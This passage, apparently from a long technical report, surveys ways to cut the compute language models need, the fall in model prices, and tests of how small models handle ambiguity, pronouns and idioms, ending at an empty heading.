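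In slides on the same work, Busbridge and colleagues say that their best recipes were up to 3 times as efficient as ordinary training, not counting the teacher's training. This gain is much smaller than the thirtyfold figure for DistilBERT, but the comparison is fairer. *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch* (2024) points out that DistilBERT's developers compared it only with its teacher, not with a small model trained with the same compute. In the paper's equal-compute experiments, ordinary distillation scored about the same on GLUE as training from scratch, although two more elaborate forms of distillation did better.

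Distillation can look much more powerful on narrow tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, with students that learned from its answers:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
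| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student does nearly as well on MATH with a fifth of the compute per token, but it loses almost a third of the score on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Alibaba had already trained these students on up to 18 trillion tokens as part of its Qwen2.5 family, whereas about 4 billion tokens can be enough for the distillation itself. An Epoch AI author weakly guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad set of abilities, but probably less than tenfold, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

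### Quantization

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. To quantize a model, a developer divides its parameters into small groups, gives each group a scale, and rounds every parameter to the nearest value available. With steps of 0.05, for example, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.15. The memory for 8 billion parameters falls in proportion to the bits, apart from a little extra for the scales:

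| Bits per parameter | Possible values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 8 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 4 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 2 GB |
| 1.58 | 3 (−1, 0 and +1) | 1.6 GB |

Quantization does not reduce the FLOP count. If a developer quantizes only the parameters, the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. The model then writes faster because the chip fetches less data, but it takes about as long as before to read a long page. To reduce the work of the arithmetic itself, developers must also quantize the numbers that pass between layers. A simple circuit for multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers combines 256 pairs of bits, while one for two 4-bit numbers combines 16. Current chips gain less than this difference suggests. Nvidia rates its Blackwell chips at about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

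When parameters are limited to three values, the chip doesn't have to multiply by them. It only has to add a number, subtract it or skip it. The additions remain, and ordinary chips have no special circuits for this kind of arithmetic. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026), a study of converting a finished model to three values, warns against claiming that such models are always faster than 16-bit ones or that the figure of 1.64 bits per parameter applies to the whole model.

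How much quality a model loses depends on how its developer trained it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and quantized them afterwards. The resulting rise in loss followed this formula:

rise in loss = c × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after quantization, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. Since a and b are similar, the damage also grows with the number of tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Beyond some point, further training makes the quantized model worse.

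This makes quantization harder to combine with overtraining. The smallest Llama 3 was trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, about twice the highest ratio in these experiments, so it should be unusually sensitive to rounding. However, the experiments used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the formula may change at larger sizes.

A developer can reduce the damage by using few bits during training, so that the model adapts to them. Kumar and colleagues found that low precision then acts like a loss of parameters:

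effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/g))

On this evidence, they suggest that training in 16 bits and training in fewer than 4 may both be wasteful. They also found that the best precision does not generally depend on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports, by contrast, that the best number of bits rises with compute, and that their formula fits poorly at low precision.

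Larger experiments at 4 bits have gone well. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the arithmetic in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, while the same model trained in 8 bits scored 62.62%. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that year with most of their parameters stored in about 4 bits.

The best-known result below 4 bits is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, also from 2025, which used three values throughout its training. Microsoft reported an average score of 54.2 on a set of tests, compared with 55.2 for Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Excluding the tables that represent the vocabulary, BitNet's parameters took up 0.4 gigabytes and Qwen's 2.6. But BitNet has 2 billion parameters, so the sixfold saving in memory did not reduce the number of operations. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) stresses that training a model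 this way is fundamentally different from converting one afterwards, so BitNet's score is weak evidence of what conversion can achieve.

Test accuracy may also miss some effects of rounding. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using six methods of quantization. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits (parameters times bits per parameter), but reliability, which includes how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was best for medium-sized models at 4 bits. Quantizing the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits did not make it less accurate on questions with typing errors, slang or stray emoji.

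### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced SparseGPT, which sets small groups of parameters to zero and adjusts the rest to compensate. It removed 50% to 60% of the parameters from models with about 175 billion parameters, without retraining, and the loss barely rose.

Pruning half of a model's parameters to zero halves the arithmetic in theory, but most chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. This pattern at best doubles their speed, and it damages the model more than pruning without that restriction. Quantization is an alternative to pruning, and Ayadi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which it gave a better trade-off between efficiency and trustworthiness.

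Developers can instead remove whole layers or rows of parameters, which leaves a smaller ordinary model that any chip can run faster. This harms the model more, so it needs retraining. Nvidia made its Minitron models this way from a model with 15 billion parameters. It reported that the versions with 8 and 4 billion parameters each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than they would have needed from scratch. Training the whole family, including the original model, took only 1.8 times less compute than training every model from scratch.

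### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large block of arithmetic in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. The router learns its own way of dividing tokens among the experts, and these divisions do not correspond neatly to subjects such as law or chemistry.

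DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and runs eight of them on each token, plus one that is always active. Scoring the experts takes about half a percent as much arithmetic as running the chosen ones. So a program can select the relevant part of its stored parameters with little computing, at least when that part is about an eighteenth of the whole (37 billion out of 671 billion). This example doesn't show whether the same is true when the part is a thousandth of the whole.

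The model saves less than eighteenfold in computing, because an ordinary model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would predict better. In a fairer comparison published in 2024, DeepSeek trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion on the same amount of text. The two performed comparably overall, although the latter was weaker on multiple-choice tests. The mixture-of-experts model needed only about 40% of the operations, a 2.5-fold saving, but more than twice the memory.

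### Attention over long texts

Methods for reducing the cost of attention differ in what they save:

- FlashAttention, from 2022, does the same comparisons between tokens in small blocks, so that the chip rarely has to use its slower memory. It made training a GPT-2 model up to 3 times faster but did not reduce the operations.
- Grouped-query attention lets several parts of the attention mechanism share the numbers they store about earlier tokens. In the smallest Llama 3 this cuts that store fourfold, to about 17 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. It leaves the number of comparisons unchanged.
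- Sparse attention skips most comparisons. In 2025 DeepSeek released a version of its model that picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in sixty. A simplified comparison still has to look at all the earlier tokens to choose them.

Only sparse attention substantially reduces the number of operations, and it saves more on longer texts. For the smallest Llama 3, removing all comparisons between tokens would save about two thirds of the operations at 128,000 tokens but almost none on a single page. Sparse attention also may miss a name that a pronoun refers to if the name appeared many pages earlier.

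Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that the time needed to compute exact attention grows at least roughly as fast as the square of the text's length, unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is false. Alman and Song showed in 2023 that the same limit applies to close approximations, except when the numbers being compared stay small.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model processes them all in one pass, as it does when reading. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how the two models' predictions compare. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies a token of its own. This procedure gives each possible output exactly the same probability as if the large model had written alone, so quality doesn't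 drop.

If the small model drafts four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8, a pass yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens, for one fetch of the parameters. Google researchers who introduced the method in 2022 reported that it made writing 2 to 3 times faster. But the large model must process five positions to produce those 3.4 tokens, so the operations per token rise about 1.5-fold, before counting the small model's work. The method doesn't help with reading, and it helps less when a chip serves many users at once, because they already share each fetch.

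### How the savings combine

Some of these gains should multiply. Overtraining cut the smallest Llama 3's operations about 3.3-fold, and a mixture-of-experts design cut DeepSeek's 2.5-fold. Together, these would give a reduction of about 8-fold. Pruning might raise that to 16-fold if it really halved the operations without harming the model. Distillation probably adds less, since a student model that has already trained on a huge amount of text gains little from a teacher model. Nobody has measured the full combination, and multiplying separate gains has overstated the total in other experiments.

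A thousandfold cut would need at least another 60-fold reduction from other sources, such as better training text or a narrower task. Those sources may already be reducing compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate, inferred from prices, that the inference compute needed for a fixed GPQA score falls about 3.2-fold a year.

| Method | What it saves | Approximate gain | How it combines with the others |
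|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Operations and memory | 3.3 times for twice the training compute | Multiplies with mixture of experts; overlaps with distillation; makes later quantization more harmful |
| Distillation | Training compute for a small model | Up to 3 times, without the teacher's training | Overlaps with overtraining |
| Pruning | Operations, if the chip can skip what is missing | Up to 2 times | Overlaps with quantization and distillation |
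| Mixture of experts | Operations, but it needs more memory | 2.5 times | Multiplies with most methods; quantization offsets the extra memory |
| 4-bit parameters | Memory and writing time, not operations | 4 times less memory | Multiplies with speculative decoding for a single user |
| Sparse attention | Operations on long texts | Up to 3 times at 128,000 tokens, almost nothing on one page | Multiplies with quantization; adds less once the text is short |
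| FlashAttention | Time, not operations | Up to 3 times in training | Adds less once sparse attention has removed most comparisons |
| Grouped-query attention | Memory, not comparisons | 4 times less for stored tokens | Multiplies with quantization of the same store |
| Speculative decoding | Writing time, while operations rise | 2 to 3 times faster | Overlaps with serving many users at once |

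## Prices and hardware use in deployed systems

Companies that run language models rarely disclose how many operations an answer takes, but they do publish their prices, usually per token. These price lists go back several years, so researchers can choose a test score, find the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and measure how fast the price fell.

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on six tests and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 by December 2024, using Microsoft's Phi 4. The price fell by a factor of 310 in 21 months, or about 27 a year. Epoch AI reports a factor of 40 a year for this case because it fits a line through all the record-low prices, and that line starts above the first price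 and ends below the last.

The 900-fold rate appears to come from matching GPT-4o on the same test. Only four models set records there, all within seven months, and the price fell about 60-fold, a pace that would give roughly 900-fold over a full year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU fell only about 9-fold a year. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI warns that these estimates don't account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to developers training their models for the tests.

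### What else goes into a price

Prices can fall much more than the number of operations per token. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By April 2024, the smallest Llama 2 scored slightly higher on MMLU and cost $0.13, about 460 times less. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and this Llama 2 has 7 billion, so the operations per token fell only 25-fold. Price cuts on the same models explain part of the remaining factor of 18. OpenAI had reduced the price of GPT-3 to $20 in September 2022, and the price of this Llama 2 fell by a third in its last four and a half months.

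Batching, or processing many users' requests together, can greatly lower the cost per token. On an H100 rented at $3 an hour, an 8-billion-parameter model writing for one user costs about $4 per million tokens, because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token. If the chip writes for 100 users at once, each fetch serves all of them and the cost falls to about $0.04, ignoring the time to fetch what the model has stored about each user's text. Batching doesn't change the number of operations per token.

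*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) splits a system's efficiency into four factors that roughly multiply: the chips, the number formats, the model's architecture, and the programs that keep the chips busy. All four affect the price, but only the architecture changes the number of operations per token.

Profit margins change too, because the first company to offer an ability can charge a high price until competitors catch up. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI studied prices on five tests of mathematics, science and games in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that the price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. These are 75-fold and 4.7-fold falls a year. Emberson and Roodman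 suggest that a short-lived premium for new abilities could explain the difference, though they did not test this. If they are right, the cost of producing an answer fell more slowly than its price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

A company may also sell below cost to win customers, or give large buyers unlisted discounts. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price lists don't show how much of that came from competition and how much from running the models more efficiently.

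### Removing competition and hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the contribution of software. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole test, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. This allows for models that write more.
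2. They kept only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted a formula in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date. The date term shows how fast the cost falls at a fixed score.
3. They repeated this with open-weight models alone. The developers of these models publish the parameters, so any company can sell access to them, and competition should keep the price close to the cost of running them.
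4. They removed the effect of cheaper hardware by multiplying the yearly factor by 0.7.

The table gives the yearly fall in cost after each step, for GPQA and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Test | All best-value models | Open-weight only | Hardware removed | 90% interval for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.4 to 7.9 |

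At a rate of 3.2 times a year, a thousandfold cut would take about six years. The GPQA interval gives a range from under 4 years to 16 years.

The hardware step is slightly questionable. Multiplying by 0.7 assumes that the same computing gets 30% cheaper each year, but according to the title of the source for that number, performance per dollar improves by around 30%. If so, the step should divide by 1.3, which gives about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year gives 3.1, so the result hardly depends on this choice.

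The estimate depends much more on which models one includes. With all the open-weight models in the GPQA data, not just the best-value ones, the yearly factor after the hardware correction is 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, so there was no clear progress on that measure. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim for other things, such as speed or abilities that GPQA doesn't test. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold gain describes the best choice available to a careful buyer, not the typical model.

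The rate also varies with the models' ability. Among the models with the highest GPQA scores, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year before any correction, and among those with the lowest it fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year. Models could read ordinary prose fairly well before they could answer hard science questions, so the slower rate may be closer to the one for everyday language.

The corrected figure still includes savings from larger batches and lower-precision numbers, which make open-weight models cheaper to run without reducing the number of operations. Tadepalli, who uses the 3.2-fold estimate, notes that prices also fell because developers spent more on training to save on running the models later. Meta did this with the smallest Llama 3. Software may therefore be cutting the operations needed by somewhat less than threefold a year.

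### Price per token and cost per task

A buyer usually wants a finished task, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they use to complete one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least money needed for a model to reach a chosen score. That spending can fall while the price per token rises. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach a score of 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token from GPT-5.2 cost more, but Epoch AI calculates that the whole test became about 3 times cheaper in eight months.

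The two measures can diverge in the other direction when a model reasons at length. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that, on some tests, the step to reasoning models matched the effect of about a tenfold increase in training compute. That estimate leaves out the computing needed for the longer answers. If a developer used the gain to train a model with a tenth of the compute, and kept the usual balance between model size and training text, the model would have about a third of the parameters and each token would take about a third of the operations. If it then wrote ten times as many tokens, each answer would take about three times as much computing as before.

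Tokens also have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, using the Kimi K3 model. Output made up about 3% of the tokens but at least half of the spending. Most of the other tokens were text the model had already processed in an earlier step, so it could reuse stored results. The shares imply that an output token costs about 5 times as much as a new input token and 50 times as much as a reused one. Output is more expensive largely because of the repeated fetching, since writing a token takes about as many operations as reading a new one.

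The design of an agent can change the cost of a task even when model prices stay the same. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured the cost of data-analysis tasks at the prices of 6 October 2026. Splitting the work among several cooperating agents raised the average cost per task by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. With a single agent, a task cost $8.46 using GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 using a model from the Chinese GLM family, but this comparison does not control for the quality of the work.

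Emberson and Roodman counted all the tokens and still estimated that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA questions with about 81% accuracy for $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy for $0.0004 each. According to Pplware, they compare this decline with a fall in the cost of computing of about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. Faster chips alone are therefore unlikely to explain the trend. But the estimate is for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model, and it includes any gains from training models specifically for these tests.

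Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looks instead at the whole market. He gives each model a single capability number based on its test scores and estimates how prices at the same capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at the same capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The whole fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. Prices showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

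Zhu cannot tell whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. In three versions of his index, the price rises 36% a year, more than doubles each year, or falls 38% a year. Each version covers a different period, and all three intervals include zero change. The main problem is that he had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Zhu has since withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold rate.

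### Why total use keeps rising

The cost of a given level of ability has fallen, but total spending has risen sharply. Alphabet plans to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and computing, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Electricity use has also risen, because the new data centres must power and cool more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model through a test rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

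Economists call it a rebound when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. If better software cut the compute needed to read a page by two-thirds in a year, but people had models read ten times as many pages, total compute would still rise 3.3-fold.

Models are also being used for larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task. A model that works for an hour to repair a program uses more compute than one that answers a question about it, but that doesn't make the question any harder to answer. The research firm Gartner, cited by Clubic, forecasts that the cost of running a process with agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models, because agents make many requests for a single task.

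Developers also use savings to pursue better models. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, Lu argues that progress can continue at an acceptable cost only if efficiency keeps doubling. Some of the recent progress came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA fixed, scores improved only about half as fast. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference on AIME and a programming test.

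None of this refutes a fall in the compute needed for a fixed task. Refuting it would require showing that reaching the same score on the same test still takes as many operations as before. Rising investment is not evidence of better software either, because companies might spend as much to stay ahead of their competitors.

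## Tests of small models on ambiguity and idiom

Researchers give the same questions to models of different sizes to test whether smaller ones still handle ambiguity, pronouns and idioms, which price lists and exam scores don't show. Very small models do well on grammar, but scores on pronouns and idioms usually keep rising up to tens of billions of parameters. No published study appears to measure the compute needed for a given idiom score, so any saving has to be worked out from model sizes.

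### Grammar in very small models

In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on short stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, close to a thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter example, learned to write fluent stories. GPT-4 graded the stories, and its grades for grammar levelled off as model size increased, while those for consistency kept improving. Fluent English on a narrow range of subjects therefore takes very few parameters. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the training stories, so the experiment doesn't show how little compute it would take to produce this ability without larger models.

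BLiMP tests a much wider range of grammar. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), it has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 89% of the time.

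The BabyLM competition limits its entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child hears before the teenage years. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, has 98 million parameters and scored about 85% on BLiMP. Llama 2 70B, which has 700 times as many parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored about the same.

Size can still matter for grammar that is rarer in training text. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested 77 models on sentence pairs in Quebec French and found a strong positive correlation between model size and accuracy. Compressing a model can also make it worse at grammar. DistilBERT, which Sanh and colleagues made from BERT, scored 51.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, compared with 56.3 for BERT. The drop was about twice as large on inferring one sentence from another.

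### Pronouns that depend on knowledge of the world

WinoGrande, released in 2019, contains about 44,000 problems modelled on Winograd schemas. Each problem has a blank and two possible nouns to fill it, so guessing scores about 50%. An algorithm removed problems that a program could solve from superficial word associations. People scored 94%, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% after seeing a few sample problems.

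Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested several families of models on WinoGrande and then on paraphrases with the blank at the end of the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Year of release | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2022 | 60% | 53% |
| OPT 66B | 2022 | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 78% | 70% |
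| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 74% | 68% |

Larger models do better within each of these families. But the smallest Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion parameters including its vocabulary tables, matches the 66-billion-parameter OPT on both versions. The compute needed to read a sentence at this level of performance therefore fell about 25-fold in two years, entirely through software. Training compute fell much less, perhaps a few-fold, because Google trained the small Gemma on more than ten times as much text as OPT's developers had collected. That estimate excludes the compute for the larger teacher model Google also used.

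A score of 68% is a low standard, because a model can reach it by reliably answering only 36% of the questions and guessing the rest with even odds. The same calculation gives 88% for people.

The lower scores on paraphrases suggest that models partly rely on the wording of the original problems, but the scoring method also changed. On the original problems, Gevers and colleagues filled in each noun and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. On the paraphrases, they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves, which can favour a shorter or more common noun whatever the sentence means. They believe the new method tests pronoun resolution better and may explain some of the drop. The testing method can change scores substantially, as their score for the largest Gemma 2 was 66%, while Google reported 83.7%.

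Leaked answers are a serious problem for the original Winograd schemas. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58% of the schemas. Leakage seems to matter less for WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of its 1,267 validation problems in RedPajama, mostly in academic papers that quoted them. Models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22. Developers could still have used WinoGrande problems in later training, and this check would not detect that.

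### Recognising several readings

Some sentences can be read in more than one way. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a test of how models handle this ambiguity. It has 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. About a third of the pairs have more than one right answer. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" if the speaker is breaking bad news, but not if the speaker is only worried.

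Liu and colleagues asked models to reword each ambiguous sentence once for every reading. Crowdworkers accepted the rewordings from GPT-4 in 32% of cases, from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in 10%, and from the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 in none. They accepted 89.7% of the rewordings that linguists had written.

A less demanding test reversed the order. Liu and colleagues generated text that could follow each reading of an ambiguous sentence. They then checked whether a model, given only the ambiguous sentence, assigned this text a higher probability than text generated to follow a version of the sentence with one noun changed. FLAN-T5 passed on 81% of the sentences, GPT-3 on 76% and LLaMA on 69%. A model's predictions may therefore allow for several readings even if the model can't describe them, and smaller models are not necessarily worse at this.

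*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on part of AmbiEnt, and they did no better. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B recognised at most 21% of the ambiguous cases, though the sample was small, with 62 ambiguous cases and 62 clear ones.

Shore and colleagues also tested models on 1,930 sentences with pronouns. Some were ambiguous, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", where either man could have been bored. Others strongly favoured one person. When asked a plain question, Llama chose the favoured person in 90% of the clear sentences but identified only 4% of the ambiguous ones. When the question allowed "Ambiguous" as an answer, GPT-4o identified 83% of the ambiguous sentences but got only 42% of the clear ones right.

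People noticed 78% of the ambiguous sentences and got 77% of the clear ones right. These figures overstate how well people did, because an answer such as "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. If only definite answers count for the clear sentences, people got 51% right, not very far above GPT-4o.

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models with 1 to 32 billion parameters could tell if Chinese sentences were ambiguous. Accuracy on the main set of 5,712 sentences ranged from 43% to 63% and did not rise steadily with model size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 53% and the 27-billion-parameter version 50%. A program that always answered "no" would score 58%, and only two of the twelve models beat that. Some models gave nearly the same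 answer to every sentence, so one-word replies may be a poor measure of their ability.

Mo and colleagues asked models to translate each ambiguous Chinese sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". Before it was tuned to follow instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the first reading 42% of the time and the second 40%. After tuning, it always gave the second. Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident.

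However, tuning also made translations of unambiguous sentences much less varied. By the paper's measure of variety, the Qwen2.5 models' translations of ambiguous sentences were 16% to 26% more varied than those of unambiguous ones, with or without tuning. The difference was similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters. This suggests that even the larger models are not very sensitive to ambiguity, and that shrinking a model does little to reduce its sensitivity.

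### Idiomatic and literal uses in English

Idiom tests show a clearer effect of size. Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025), in *Stands to Reason*, compared models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all stored at about 6 bits per parameter. Three of their tests are in English:

- FLUTE asks whether a sentence containing an idiom agrees with a paraphrase.
- MAGPIE asks whether a phrase in a passage is idiomatic or literal.
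- DICE asks the same, but uses exactly the same form of each phrase in both senses, so that a model has to rely on the context.

The scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers, with 1 the best possible:

| Model | FLUTE | MAGPIE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
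| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The smallest model does well on FLUTE but fails DICE, where always giving the same answer would score 0.33. It can often match a common idiom to its meaning, but it can't determine whether the writer intends that meaning. For example, it may link "the farmer kicked the bucket" to "died" even when the story mentions milk running across the floor, which shows that the phrase is literal.

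The larger models may be better than these scores suggest. Phelps and colleagues checked samples of the answers marked wrong from versions of these models that write out their reasoning. For models with 14 billion parameters or more, they judged between a third and 60% of these answers to be valid, because the test's label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. They judged almost none of the smaller models' to be valid, so the true gap between small and large models is probably wider than the scores show. They did not test people on the same questions.

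### Idioms that are rare in training text

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects other than English. Native speakers chose idioms in common use, so those in Yoruba, Kazakh or Tamil are familiar to speakers, but models have seen much less text in those languages than in Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

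In one test, models saw an idiom with no context and had to pick its meaning from four options:

| Model | Chinese, Japanese and Russian | 12 languages and dialects with little text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.3% | 23.7% |

Gemma is about 2 points behind Gemini in the first group of languages but 25 points behind in the second. This is the best available evidence that a smaller model can keep common idioms while losing rare ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the developers also used different training text and Google has not disclosed Gemini's size. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), another idiom study covering six languages, did not compare models of different sizes within a family either.

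With context added, the strongest models had trouble with literal uses of idioms. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, Gemini chose the right meaning for 99% of figurative uses but only 40% of literal ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 82% and 49%, so its average over both uses was only 4 points below Gemini's. The low scores on literal uses may be partly due to the test's question, "What does the phrase mean?", which encourages models to give the idiom's dictionary meaning.

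Some of the low scores look unreliable, possibly because of how Almheiri and colleagues ran the models. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 44% over the whole test, while the Llama model it was made from scored 64%. But when Phelps and colleagues compared the same two models on English idioms, the reasoning version did slightly better on three of their four tests.

### How much room idioms and facts need

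Language models also do worse on facts that appear in few of their training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each quiz question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant, and over 55% when around 10,000 were.

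In principle, a model needs few parameters to store idioms. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies in 2024 and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 1 bit if each fact appeared only 100 times in training. If English has 25,000 idioms and each takes 100 bits to store, they would fill 2.5 million parameters at the lower rate, which would fit in a model with 8 million parameters. Small models probably miss rare idioms because the idioms appear too few times in the training text and the models have so much else to learn. A developer who needed a small model to know rare idioms could repeat them in training.

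Allusions are harder to list. A writer who calls a colleague's plan "a modest proposal" may be referring to Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children, and a reader needs to know the satire to see the insult. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and textbooks together hold less than 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. Storing that much knowledge could therefore take billions of parameters, although a program might not have to multiply by all of them for each token.

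### Definitions, lookup and longer reasoning

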